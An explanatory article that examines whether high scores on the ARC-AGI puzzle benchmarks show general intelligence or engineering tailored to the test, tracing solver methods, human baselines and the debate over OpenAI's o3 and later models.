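# Do high ARC scores show general intelligence or benchmark-specific engineering?

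## What ARC tests and how people do on it

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a set of visual puzzles for testing artificial intelligence. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published it in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The benchmark is now called ARC-AGI, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Since 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet started with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, has released new versions and run a yearly contest.

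AI systems did badly on ARC for about five years. Then scores rose fast, and people disagreed over what had changed. A system can reach a high score by adapting to puzzles that are new to it, which is what Chollet set out to measure. It can also reach the same score because its builders did the adapting beforehand, by studying ARC puzzles, working out what tends to come up, and preparing the system for similar puzzles.

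### One puzzle, worked through

Here is a made-up puzzle, cut down to single rows. R is a red cell, B is a blue cell and a dot is an empty one.

```
Example 1   R . . . B .        ->   . . . R B .
Example 2   . R . . . . B      ->   . . . . . R B
Example 3   B . . . R .        ->   B R . . . .
Test        . B . . . . . R    ->   ?
```

From Example 1 alone, a solver might guess that red moves three cells to the right. In Example 2 it moves four, so the distance can't be fixed. "Red moves right until it touches blue" fits both of these rows and fails on Example 3, where red goes left. What fits all three is that red moves towards blue until they touch, a rule that Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, uses as one of his illustrations. The answer to the test row is therefore `. B R . . . . .`

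Real ARC grids are two-dimensional, measure up to 30 by 30 cells, and use a palette of ten colours. Each puzzle usually gives about three examples. The solver has to draw the whole answer, including its height and width, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong. The solver gets two guesses for each test grid (the 2019 rules allowed three). A score is the percentage of puzzles solved.

ARC puzzles are meant to require only minimal knowledge: that objects hold together and persist, that some things seem to pursue goals, how to count to about ten, and simple geometry such as symmetry or inside and outside. Psychologists call this Core Knowledge. Children have it by about age four, according to *ARC Prize 2024*, a report on that year's contest by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025). No puzzle requires language or facts about the world.

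### Skill and where it came from

ARC's puzzles are based on a definition of intelligence. Chollet complained in 2019 that AI researchers kept measuring skill at particular games and mistaking it for intelligence. In people, skill at chess is a sign of intelligence, because nobody is born knowing the game. A strong player must have learned it using a general ability that would have helped with other things too. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but its methods carried over only to similar board games.

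On this view, developers can give a machine skill by supplying prior knowledge or data. An engineer who solves an IQ-test question and writes the solution as a program has supplied all the intelligence involved. With enough data, a lookup table that returns the answer for the nearest stored case will master any video game, but it will still be nearly useless at anything else.

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how well a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. If two systems reach the same skill from the same experience, the one that started with less built-in knowledge counts as more intelligent. His formal definition, which uses algorithmic information theory, gives more credit for tasks that demand more generalization and less credit to systems that rely heavily on prior knowledge or experience.

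The developer's knowledge therefore counts as well as the system's. Machine-learning researchers usually ask whether a system can handle cases missing from its own training data. Chollet asked for developer-aware generalization, which means handling situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. For example, a program that sorts pictures by hand-written rules has no training data, so every picture is new to it. But its author looked at some pictures while writing the rules, and by Chollet's standard those pictures are not new.

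An ARC score does not measure this efficiency directly. Chollet tried to limit the role of priors and experience through the puzzles' design, but the score is not adjusted for what a system learned before the test. He acknowledged that he could not quantify how much generalization a puzzle demands, that he had not shown ARC scores predict anything outside ARC, and that a thousand puzzles might overlap enough to allow shortcuts. So a high score is evidence of efficient learning only to the extent that the puzzles were new to the system and its builders, and much of the later dispute is about whether they were.

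The definition itself has critics. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, accepts that efficient skill acquisition is a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of rival definitions of AGI, objects that a definition relying on one class of abstraction puzzle may end up measuring aptitude at that class. This would be a problem for interpreting ARC scores even if nobody ever prepared a system for the test.

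### Hidden puzzles and two kinds of overfitting

Chollet designed ARC to resist memorization in two ways. Each puzzle has its own rule and only a handful of examples, so a statistical learner has little to fit. The puzzles used for scoring are also secret, so developers can't solve them in advance and write the answers into a program.

ARC-AGI-1, the original set, has 1,000 puzzles. Anyone can download 400 for training and 400 for evaluation. Another 100 are semi-private. The Foundation uses them to test commercial models through a company's API, so the puzzles reach the company's servers and could leak. The last 100 are private and are used only to score contest entries that run offline. Four contests used the same 100 private puzzles. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ARC-AGI-2* that entrants received about 10,000 scores on them, each of which revealed a little about the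 hidden puzzles.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but rules that interact. In one puzzle the solver has to crop the grid to a frame, rescale the coloured shapes and fit each into the hole that matches it. The hidden part has 120 semi-private and 120 private puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). Its makers balanced the evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differs by no more than one percentage point between them. On ARC-AGI-1 the public evaluation puzzles were generally easier than the private ones, so a system could score lower on the private set without having overfitted.

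ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the example pairs with games. Each game is played on a 64-by-64 grid with a few keys and sometimes a click, and has no instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private. The semi-private and private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

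That last choice reflects a loss of confidence that keeping puzzles secret is enough to protect the test. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the report that introduced the games, describes how a developer can get round a hidden set that resembles the public one. A model invents ARC-style puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on its own reasoning, perhaps for millions of puzzles. Some of these will resemble the hidden ones, even though the developer has never seen them.

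The same report describes two kinds of overfitting. Task-specific overfitting is a high score on games that the system or its builders already knew. To show how little such a score means, the Foundation released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Domain-specific overfitting is a high score on unseen games that comes from preparing for ARC-like games. Builders can do this by training a model on synthetic lookalikes, or by writing ARC strategies into its harness, the software around a model that sets its prompts, memory, tools and number of attempts. The replay program fails on hidden games, but a system prepared for ARC-like games can still score well on them. The sign of domain-specific overfitting is a gain on ARC without gains elsewhere. The Foundation therefore aims to keep its official leaderboard for general-purpose models that, as far as it can tell,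 nobody has specially prepared for ARC.

The distinction is not sharp. In 2019 Chollet himself proposed that a solver start from a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language with operations written by hand for one kind of problem. He thought that putting Core Knowledge into such a language was critical to progress in general AI. But writing the language is also a way for people to prepare a solver for ARC. It counts as more than that only if the language helps with problems other than grids.

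### Counting actions

The grid puzzles record only whether the answer is right. In ARC-AGI-3 the Foundation also counts how many actions a player needs, and compares the count with a human baseline. It calls the result Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. For a single level the formula is

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the player took. If the baseline is 10 actions and a model takes 20, then S = (10/20)² = 0.25, and the model scores 25% for the level. With 100 actions it would score 1%. Without the squaring, a player who needed twice as many moves as people do would still get half marks, and the Foundation thought that too generous. A player who beats the baseline can earn a little extra, up to 115% according to the *ARC-AGI-3* report, though the formula as printed would allow 132%.

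Later levels count more toward a game's score. In a five-level game, the first level is worth one fifteenth of the score and the fifth is worth five fifteenths. Unfinished levels earn nothing, and a game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The total score is the average over all games.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. RHAE is closer to Chollet's definition than the percentage of correct answers is, because it penalizes a model for needing more experience within the game. But it still doesn't account for the prior knowledge and earlier practice that concerned him in 2019, including what a model learned in training.

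### What "human-level" means

The Foundation describes all three versions as solvable by people, meaning that each puzzle is solved by at least one person. Readers can easily mistake this for a claim about the average person's score.

The early human scores on ARC-AGI-1 came from a small sample of two testers, who scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles and together solved all of them. For *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,729 workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and gave most of them five public puzzles, with three tries at each. About ten people attempted each of the 800 public puzzles. The average score was 76.2% on the training set and 64.2% on the evaluation set. With two tries, the number that models now get, the evaluation average was 60.2%. Still, 790 of the 800 puzzles were solved by at least one person.

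Many participants dropped out partway, so LeGris and colleagues estimate that the average score on the evaluation set, with three tries per puzzle, is between 55.9% and 68.9%, depending on how the dropouts would have done. They caution that such an average also depends on the pay and who signs up, and they consider whether anyone can solve a puzzle at all a more durable fact. Both measures are sound, but they set very different standards. A system that scored 70% on the public evaluation set would beat the average participant but still solve far fewer puzzles than the participants did collectively.

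For ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation itself tested 407 people in person and paid them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. Every puzzle in the evaluation sets was solved by at least two people, because the makers discarded any that fewer than two could solve. On average, participants solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% when Chollet and colleagues aggregated the results by puzzle. Occupation, programming experience and fondness for puzzles made no clear difference, which supports the claim that the puzzles need no special training.

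ARC-AGI-3 has a similar condition. About ten members of the public try each candidate game, and it is included only if at least two of them finish every level on their first encounter. Games that fail go back to their designers. 486 people tested 414 candidates. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, a data release that counts 458 participants, lists the results for the 25 public games. Its figures add up to 342 plays, of which 145 (about 42%) reached the end. All ten people who played one game finished it, while two of fourteen finished another.

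The same release announced a scoring change in April 2026. Until then, the baseline for each level was the second-best player's action count, so one person's lucky early choice could set a baseline that skill alone would not reach. ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player's count and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. Scores changed by only about half a percentage point for both people and models.

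This median covers only the players who completed the level. A score of 100% therefore means keeping up with a typical successful player on level after level, which a typical tester does not do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had a stake in the comparison because it was arguing that the Foundation's harness understated its model's ability. Still, the estimate is plausible given the completion figures, since fewer than half the plays reach the end and the others earn partial credit. The hidden games are harder, so the average on those is presumably lower.

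### What a high score would show

In 2019, Chollet suggested that a human-level ARC solver would let people program a computer to do much of what human thinking covers by showing it a few examples. He called the idea "highly speculative" and compared it with the old hope that a chess program would reveal how thought works.

The Foundation now treats ARC as a test that can rule out general intelligence but cannot establish it. When it released the human data in April 2026, with models far behind people, it wrote that "we do not yet have AGI" and called the data "the receipt". By September a model had nearly saturated the games, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* repeated an earlier warning that this would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is messier. These positions are consistent if any general intelligence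 would pass ARC but a narrower system might pass too. On that view, no score on any one version can settle the matter. Chollet's own criterion, which does not depend on a single version, is that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Critics could accuse him of moving the goalposts.

A high ARC score isn't enough on its own to show general intelligence. If builders tuned a system to puzzles they knew, its score should fall sharply on hidden ones. If the score holds up, that rules out only this kind of tuning. The system could still have been prepared for ARC-like puzzles rather than being general, because either kind of system should do well on hidden puzzles of a familiar kind.

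A new format is a better test of generality, at least until developers have had time to prepare for it. A general system should keep much of its ability when the tasks change from grids to games, while the score of a system prepared for grids should drop sharply and recover once its developers have worked on games too. This comparison is rough, because both systems will score lower if the new version is also harder. Experimenters can also remove the strategies that people wrote into a harness. If the developers, rather than the system, did the work of adapting to the tasks, removing those strategies should eliminate most of the score.

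A system can produce a correct grid by applying the wrong rule, so a right answer does not show how the system reached it. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) examines this problem by comparing people with three reasoning models on ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style puzzles grouped by concept. Given the near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-1, *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a model can reuse the rule behind a right answer on closely related problems. A system that found the intended rule should solve these variants too, while one that used a shortcut will often fail them.

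## How systems built for ARC reach their scores

Teams have to publish their code to win money in the ARC contests, so outsiders can usually see how much of the work people did before the test. The winning entries of 2020 got their knowledge of grids from operations that programmers wrote. Later winners got more of it from training data and from the examples in the puzzle being solved, which made it harder to tell whether people or the system had done the adapting.

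### Search over hand-written operations

Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, hosted the first ARC contest in 2020. The winner, who went by icecuber, wrote 142 elementary grid operations by hand. For each puzzle, the winning program searched for chains of these operations that turned the example inputs into their outputs, then ran those chains on the test grid. It solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. According to Chollet and colleagues' report on the 2024 contest, no deep-learning entry scored above 1%.

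If any operation can follow any other, there are about 2.9 million chains of three operations and 407 million chains of four, so finding a rule with many steps soon takes too much computation. In *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge*, Ferré (2021) doubts that the method could scale to larger sets of puzzles. He also quotes icecuber as saying, "I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI."

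One can still argue that this is reasoning. The hidden puzzles were new to icecuber too, and the program had to search for a chain that would solve each one. Chollet had presented ARC as a problem of finding programs, and he and his colleagues describe program search as deep recombination of a small set of generic parts.

The argument against treating icecuber's score as evidence of general intelligence is that icecuber did the hard work by choosing which operations the program could combine. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that ARC puzzles share a narrow structure, in that each has one correct answer, which follows from the simplest rule that fits. A program can therefore succeed by exploiting a representation that its builders chose, without exploring anything. The next few contests fit this argument, since the top score rose from 20% to 33% by the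 end of 2023 mainly because people wrote better languages for the search to use.

Chollet and colleagues also report that all the 2020 entries combined would have solved 49% of the private puzzles. Different programmers had evidently thought of different operations. About half the private puzzles could therefore be solved by brute-force search, using little compute and a wide enough set of operations. This reflects a weakness in the test as much as an achievement of the solvers.

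The modern version of this approach is AlexNot, a 2026 solver with no neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes how it evolves programs, favours those that compress the examples most, and uses pattern-matchers based on Core Knowledge to decide what to try. It solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles (13.33%), for a few thousandths of a cent each. That is more impressive than the same score on ARC-AGI-1 would be, because ARC-AGI-2 leaves out the puzzles that brute force could solve. Case and Danger compare the score with those of the top three teams in the 2025 contest, but those teams were scored on private puzzles.

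They also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, and scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. They conclude that the two approaches work better together, but the gain is small. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, ran the released NVARC model four times and got an average of 28.96%, so AlexNot added perhaps two or three points. The NVARC model's own scores varied between identical setups, with a standard deviation of about two points.

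A better argument for AlexNot's generality comes from outside ARC. Case and Danger adapted AlexNot to recover known differential equations in physics, biology and business from sparse, noisy data. This suggests that its search method is useful beyond grids, though presumably someone still had to give it a vocabulary for equations.

### Training on the test puzzle

MindsAI, a team that included Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, began using test-time training on ARC in 2023. This method updates a model's weights on a puzzle's examples before the model produces an answer. In 2024 MindsAI reached 55.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. It did not publish its code, so first prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5% with the same general technique.

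NVARC, which follows the ARChitects' design, won the 2025 contest with 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Nguyen and Trinh describe the released version, which works like this:

1. Before the contest, the builders trained a language model with four billion parameters on 3.26 million samples from 104,539 puzzles. About 90% of the puzzles were synthetic. They also cut the model's vocabulary to 16 symbols, ten of them colours, so it can write little except grids.
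2. For each test puzzle, the program makes 128 altered copies of the examples by rotating, reflecting and recolouring them. It trains a fresh set of add-on weights on these copies.
3. The program shows the model 16 versions of the test grid. For each version it keeps every answer to which the model gives a probability above 0.2, which can be four at most.
4. It turns the answers back to the original orientation and colours, and has the model rate each one again in eight new versions.
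5. It submits the two answers with the highest scores. An answer's score is the number of times the search found it, minus its average negative log-likelihood (a measure of how improbable the model considers it).

The last three steps work as a vote. If the model has picked up the rule, it should give the same answer however the grid is oriented, while a mistake that depends on the orientation will tend to get fewer votes.

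The strongest evidence that these systems learn on the spot is how poorly models score without test-time training. Chollet and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that no system predicting grids with fixed weights had scored above 11% on ARC-AGI-1, while the leading systems with test-time training scored above 50%. What the models had learned beforehand was not enough for a high score without training on the puzzle's own examples.

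Akyürek and colleagues tested which parts of test-time training matter in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (2024). Their models solved up to six times as many puzzles with test-time training as with ordinary fine-tuning alone. When they left out the rotations and other transformations, the number solved fell by more than half. When they trained one set of add-on weights on all the test puzzles together, rather than a separate set for each, it fell by only about a quarter. So adapting to the individual puzzle helped, but much of the benefit depended on the researchers knowing that a rule in ARC usually still holds when the grid is rotated. That isn't true of text, or of many pictures of the real world.

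Nguyen and Trinh's experiments with training data also suggest that the recipe is fitted to ARC. They trained the NVARC model further on 1,920 records of real ARC puzzles, and its average score on the semi-private set rose from 28.96% to 31.72%. They also generated 95,993 puzzles from 12,000 rules, checking that the rules behaved differently and that simple shortcuts failed. No model trained on the generated puzzles did better than the one trained only on real puzzles, and one trained on both scored 28.61%.

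The synthetic puzzles don't look much like ARC puzzles. The output grid has the same shape as the input in about 10% of their example pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set, and every synthetic input has a colour key along its border. If the model had been learning how to infer grid rules in general, 12,000 new rules should have helped. The puzzles may have been bad, since Nguyen and Trinh did not check whether people could solve them. But the results suggest that performance depends on how closely the training puzzles resemble the test.

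The move to ARC-AGI-2 might seem to settle the question against test-time training. Chollet and colleagues ran older systems on the semi-private puzzles of both versions in 2025:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| icecuber (2020) | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| The ARChitects (2024) | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| OpenAI's o3, medium setting | 53.0% | 3.0% |

The ARChitects' solver and o3, a general-purpose reasoning model, both lost nearly all of their scores on ARC-AGI-2. Because the drop was equal for both kinds of system, it isn't evidence of which one reasons more generally, and the new puzzles were much harder. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that all seven systems with scores on both versions did worse on the second, with relative losses from 23% to 77%. MindsAI had the largest loss, and it scored 12.6% on ARC-AGI-2 after another year of work. The ARChitects' redesigned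 2025 system scored 16.5%.

### Writing the rule or drawing the answer

The systems in the last section use transduction, which means they predict the output grid directly. A solver that uses induction writes a program, checks that it reproduces the examples, and runs it on the test grid. Ryan Greenblatt's 2024 solver did this by having GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle. In the toy puzzle where red moves towards blue, an inductive solver would have to state that rule in code, while a transductive solver would only have to put red in the right cell.

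Induction has the advantage that the solver can test a program on the examples and discard it if it gets one wrong. A program can fit every example and still fail on the test grid, but Nguyen and Trinh found that programs that passed the check gave their system a second answer that was usually reliable.

When transduction began to work in late 2023, researchers noticed that it solved different puzzles from program search. The systems' different training could have explained this. Li and colleagues tested that possibility in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024), which won the contest's first prize for papers. They wrote seed programs for ARC-like puzzles and had a language model produce many variations. Then they trained two copies of the same neural network on the same puzzles, one to write programs and the other to draw grids.

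The program writer solved about 38% of the public evaluation set, and the grid predictor, with test-time training, solved about 43%. Together they solved about 57%. The program writer did better at exact computation and at puzzles that combine several concepts, while the grid predictor did better at fuzzier perceptual puzzles.

The two copies of the network had the same design and learned from the same puzzles, yet each failed on many that the other solved. A person who has understood a rule can usually both describe it and carry it out, so it is difficult to treat either copy's score as a measure of how well the network understands ARC. Combining the two copies raises the score, but the builders combined them because they had seen what each one lacked.

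### Very small networks

Several solvers from 2025 contain no language model and start from random weights. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), with 27 million parameters, alternates between a fast module and a slow one, a design loosely based on the brain. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), with seven million parameters, uses one small network to revise its answer repeatedly. TRM reached about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and the paper that introduced it won first prize from ARC Prize in 2025.

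*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) reports the Foundation's test on HRM of whether a clever architecture could replace scale, as these scores seemed to suggest. HRM scored 32% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Replacing its two-module design with an ordinary transformer of similar size changed the score on public puzzles by only a few points. The refinement loop, in which the model feeds its answer back in and tries to improve it, mattered far more. Going from no refinement to a single round added 13 points.

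The Foundation also tested HRM with less training data. HRM normally trains on the example pairs of the evaluation puzzles along with other puzzles, and it solved 41% of the public evaluation set this way. When trained only on the evaluation puzzles' examples, it still solved 31%. So most of the score came from fitting the puzzles on the test, and training on other puzzles added only 10 percentage points.

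Training on those examples is fair, because every solver gets them and the test answers stay hidden. In effect, HRM does test-time training on the whole evaluation set at once. But it identifies each puzzle by a learned label, so it can't attempt a new puzzle without more training. A high score therefore isn't evidence that it has learned a reusable skill of working out rules.

In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card and reached a score similar to those of HRM and TRM. Like them, it learns from the examples of the training and evaluation puzzles, with a label for each puzzle. The similar score fits the Foundation's finding that the special architecture did not make the difference. On ARC-AGI-2, the transformer scored 7%.

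CompressARC, by Isaac Liao, has no training set. It starts from scratch on each puzzle and looks for the most compact description of the puzzle's grids. ARC Prize lists it at about 20% to 34% on ARC-AGI-1, depending on the set of puzzles, and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Its prior knowledge is in the design of the network, which treats rotated, reflected and recoloured grids alike.

By Chollet's own definition, the tiny models deserve more credit than their scores suggest, because they learn from far less data. A small network that solves 45% of the test puzzles was trained on about a thousand puzzles and altered copies of them, while a large language model that solves 50% was trained on a large part of the internet. So far, though, the tiny models have shown this efficiency only on problems whose structure their builders knew in advance.

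### The 2026 contest

In the last official ARC-AGI-2 contest, held in 2026, four teams scored above 85% on the private puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the December 4 results (Faisal, 2026). Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, compared with a winning score of 24.03% in 2025. As before, the solvers had to run without internet access on four modest graphics cards, with twelve hours for all 240 hidden puzzles.

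One of the top-ranked designs uses a general coding model as an agent. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, ran Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an openly available language model, inside Codex, software for coding agents. Several agents work on a puzzle independently, each in its own workspace, where it writes and tests programs that transform the grids. A refiner agent then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate answers. This system scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private puzzles.

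Much of the engineering dealt with memory and speed rather than puzzles. The model was too big for the contest's computers, so Frieder removed some of its parts, stored most of the rest at three bits per number, and retrained it to limit the damage. He also changed the software that runs the model so that it used less memory, and trained a small helper model so that the main model could generate text faster. He concludes that no single component explains the result.

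Fitting a model onto a small computer is different work from preparing it for ARC. The ARC Prize Foundation had measured another general model, Qwen3.8-27B, at 42.36% on the semi-private puzzles without the contest's twelve-hour limit. Nguyen and Trinh's first offline version of it scored 26.81%. They raised this to 44.03%, mostly by using the twelve hours better: they capped how long the model could think, gave every test grid one long attempt before starting any second attempts, and added a program check. They also trained the model on 1,036 of its own correct solutions, but this contributed less. The final system scored about as well as the unmodified model had without the time limit, so the engineering mostly let the model use an ability it already had.

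The same team's best result was 56.67%, with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model Frieder used. Frieder scored 87.22% on the same hardware, 30 points higher. Some of that gap may come from running the model faster, which allows more attempts. Some probably comes from having agents write programs, test them and revise each other's work, which is also how people use coding models on ordinary software. Some may come from preparation for ARC. Frieder trained on records of the agents' own work, and one of the two submissions he selected for each contest used weights from reinforcement learning. It isn't possible to say how much each contributed without scores for the system with each part removed in turn.

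The best evidence for the more general reading is that the approach also worked on games. Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with the same base model and agent software. Its agents try short batches of actions, then record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files they can consult later. The model's weights do not change during a game. NVARC's model could not attempt the games because it can write only grids. But Frieder had to design a separate procedure for the games, so people still did part of the adapting.

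Other teams also did well at both contests. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs came second on ARC-AGI-2 and first on ARC-AGI-3's games, with 72.56%, and Fields Model came second on the games. Midway through the contest, ARC Prize reported that Tufa Labs had kept its harness light because hand-built tools for the games lowered its score. In the early years, by contrast, systems improved mainly through better hand-written operations.

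Purpose-built training still works, however. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard in 2026, above the previous year's winning score. The general coding models scored much higher, but they started with far more prior knowledge. Their developers may also have trained them on ARC-like puzzles before release, and the contestants' published code wouldn't show whether they did.

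## General-purpose models on hidden tasks and new versions

Contestants build their systems for ARC, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell general-purpose models. A high score from a general-purpose model is better evidence of generality, as long as the company did not also train it on ARC-like puzzles. Outsiders can't inspect the training data, so they have had to infer whether this happened from scores, prices and a few lines of the models' reasoning.

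### The o3 result

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model (a language model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers). The Foundation had tested it on the 100 semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and published the scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, using about 57 million tokens (word fragments) per puzzle for the higher score. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year.

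Chollet, who wrote the post, called this "a genuine breakthrough". He argued that older language models store millions of small programs and fetch whichever fits the prompt, so they fail when none fits. He thought o3 could combine stored programs into a new one by searching through many possible chains of thought, with some kind of evaluator model picking out the promising ones. He was guessing, since OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked. He also saw a weakness in this method, because a chain of thought is a program in English, and a computer can't run it on the examples to check it, as it could with Python.

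He did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He also mentioned that a large ensemble of low-compute contest entries could now score 81% on the private puzzles, so reaching o3's level did not require a general-purpose model.

The Foundation's chart labelled the model "tuned". OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles, and the Foundation had not tested a version without that training.

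OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, and under 3% on ARC-AGI-2 at both. OpenAI said this was a different model, adapted for chat and running with less computing power. The company had not trained it directly on ARC, though its training data probably included public puzzles. Because so much changed at once, we can't tell from the drop from 76% to 53% how much the ARC training had helped. But a model without direct ARC training still solved about half of the hidden puzzles, roughly ten times as many as GPT-4o.

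### Whether the training was fair

*ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated :(*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI can't replace most human work because it can't learn new tasks from little data, and that ARC tests exactly this ability. On that view, a model that first needed training on ARC puzzles has not really passed. As far as anyone knew, the other language models on the chart had no such training, so the comparison favored o3.

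The reply is that the public training puzzles are meant to be trained on. Chollet and colleagues describe them as a way to show the format and let a system learn the Core Knowledge it needs. Contest entrants train on them too. The hidden puzzles have different rules, so memorizing the public answers would not solve them. An OpenAI employee said that the public puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that the company did no extra fine-tuning for ARC.

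This shows that OpenAI followed the rules, but it doesn't show how a model would score if it had never seen ARC before, as was the case for the people in the human studies. That score matters more for Chollet's idea of developer-aware generalization.

### Marcus's criticisms, two years on

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, accepted that the test had followed its own rules. But in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, he objected that viewers of OpenAI's announcement could easily think o3 had taken the test without training for it. The charts also left out rival results, including one from MIT about halfway between o3 and its predecessor, o1. Marcus wanted to see the score of a model without ARC training, and wrote that Chollet agreed.

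Other researchers had some of the same reservations. Thomas Wolf, co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, had hoped that models close to AGI would not need training for a particular task. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies analogy, complained in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* that the name "ARC-AGI" seemed to equate solving the puzzles with general intelligence. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, called o3's result "a very impressive leap" in *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning*, but wanted an open-source replication before judging it.

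After the April release, Marcus (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's dirty December o3 demo doesn't readily replicate* that the result gave him "Theranos vibes", after the blood-testing company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. The Foundation had tried to run the released o3 at its high setting and got answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. The Theranos comparison was unfair, because the Foundation had run the December test itself and the April model was different. Marcus also noted that MIT's best score, 61%, was higher than the released o3's, but MIT's score was on the public evaluation puzzles, which were easier. He was right, though, that customers could not buy the system OpenAI had shown.

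Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026, at a negligible cost per puzzle.

Marcus's *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect* makes a deeper criticism. Neural networks generalize better to problems that resemble their training data, so o3 might work only where developers can generate lots of practice problems in advance, as they can for mathematics, code and IQ-style puzzles. Marcus had seen no evidence that it worked on open-ended problems.

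The evidence from 2026 weakens this criticism but does not refute it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, nearly saturated the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, which were designed to differ from the public ones. Faisal mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's model Claude, and nobody could have trained a model on solved copies of that problem. However, a game has a definite way to win, and a computer can check a proof. Marcus's doubt still applies to work that can't be checked in these ways.

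Marcus welcomed GPT-6 Astra as support for his long-held view that AI needs symbolic models of the world. *On Progress Toward AGI*, by gleem, quotes him calling it "pretty impressive" and "extraordinarily vindicating". ARC Prize found that the model kept notes on the games in an algebraic shorthand it came up with itself, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". This supports Marcus's view that symbols are useful for reasoning more than it supports the view that engineers have to build them in.

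### Forecasts after o3

People had used ARC as one of the main arguments that language models would not lead to AGI, so o3's score made some people expect AGI sooner. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who worry about AI risk write, a commenter who had found Chollet's arguments convincing called it a huge update. The LessWrong post was more hesitant because of o3's training. The ARC-AGI-2 results then gave people a reason to expect AGI later. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared that score with 60% for typical people.

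General-purpose models went from 3% to over 90% on ARC-AGI-2 in about fifteen months, so the people who expected fast progress were right. The 3% figure was accurate, but it was not a sign of a lasting limit.

Chollet's forecasts were fairly accurate. In December 2024 he predicted that o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, and that AI would become competitive with people on cost fairly soon. The Foundation's predictions about what AI would find hard were less accurate. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues wrote that accuracy on the grid puzzles was now mostly a matter of engineering, while solving them efficiently still needed new science. By December, four teams had passed 85% on the contest's modest hardware, and at least one of the top designs owed much of its success to engineering. The Foundation had also expected AI to need many more actions than people in the games. ARC Prize later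 reported that GPT-6 Astra, at its maximum setting, beat the human baseline on 96% of levels.

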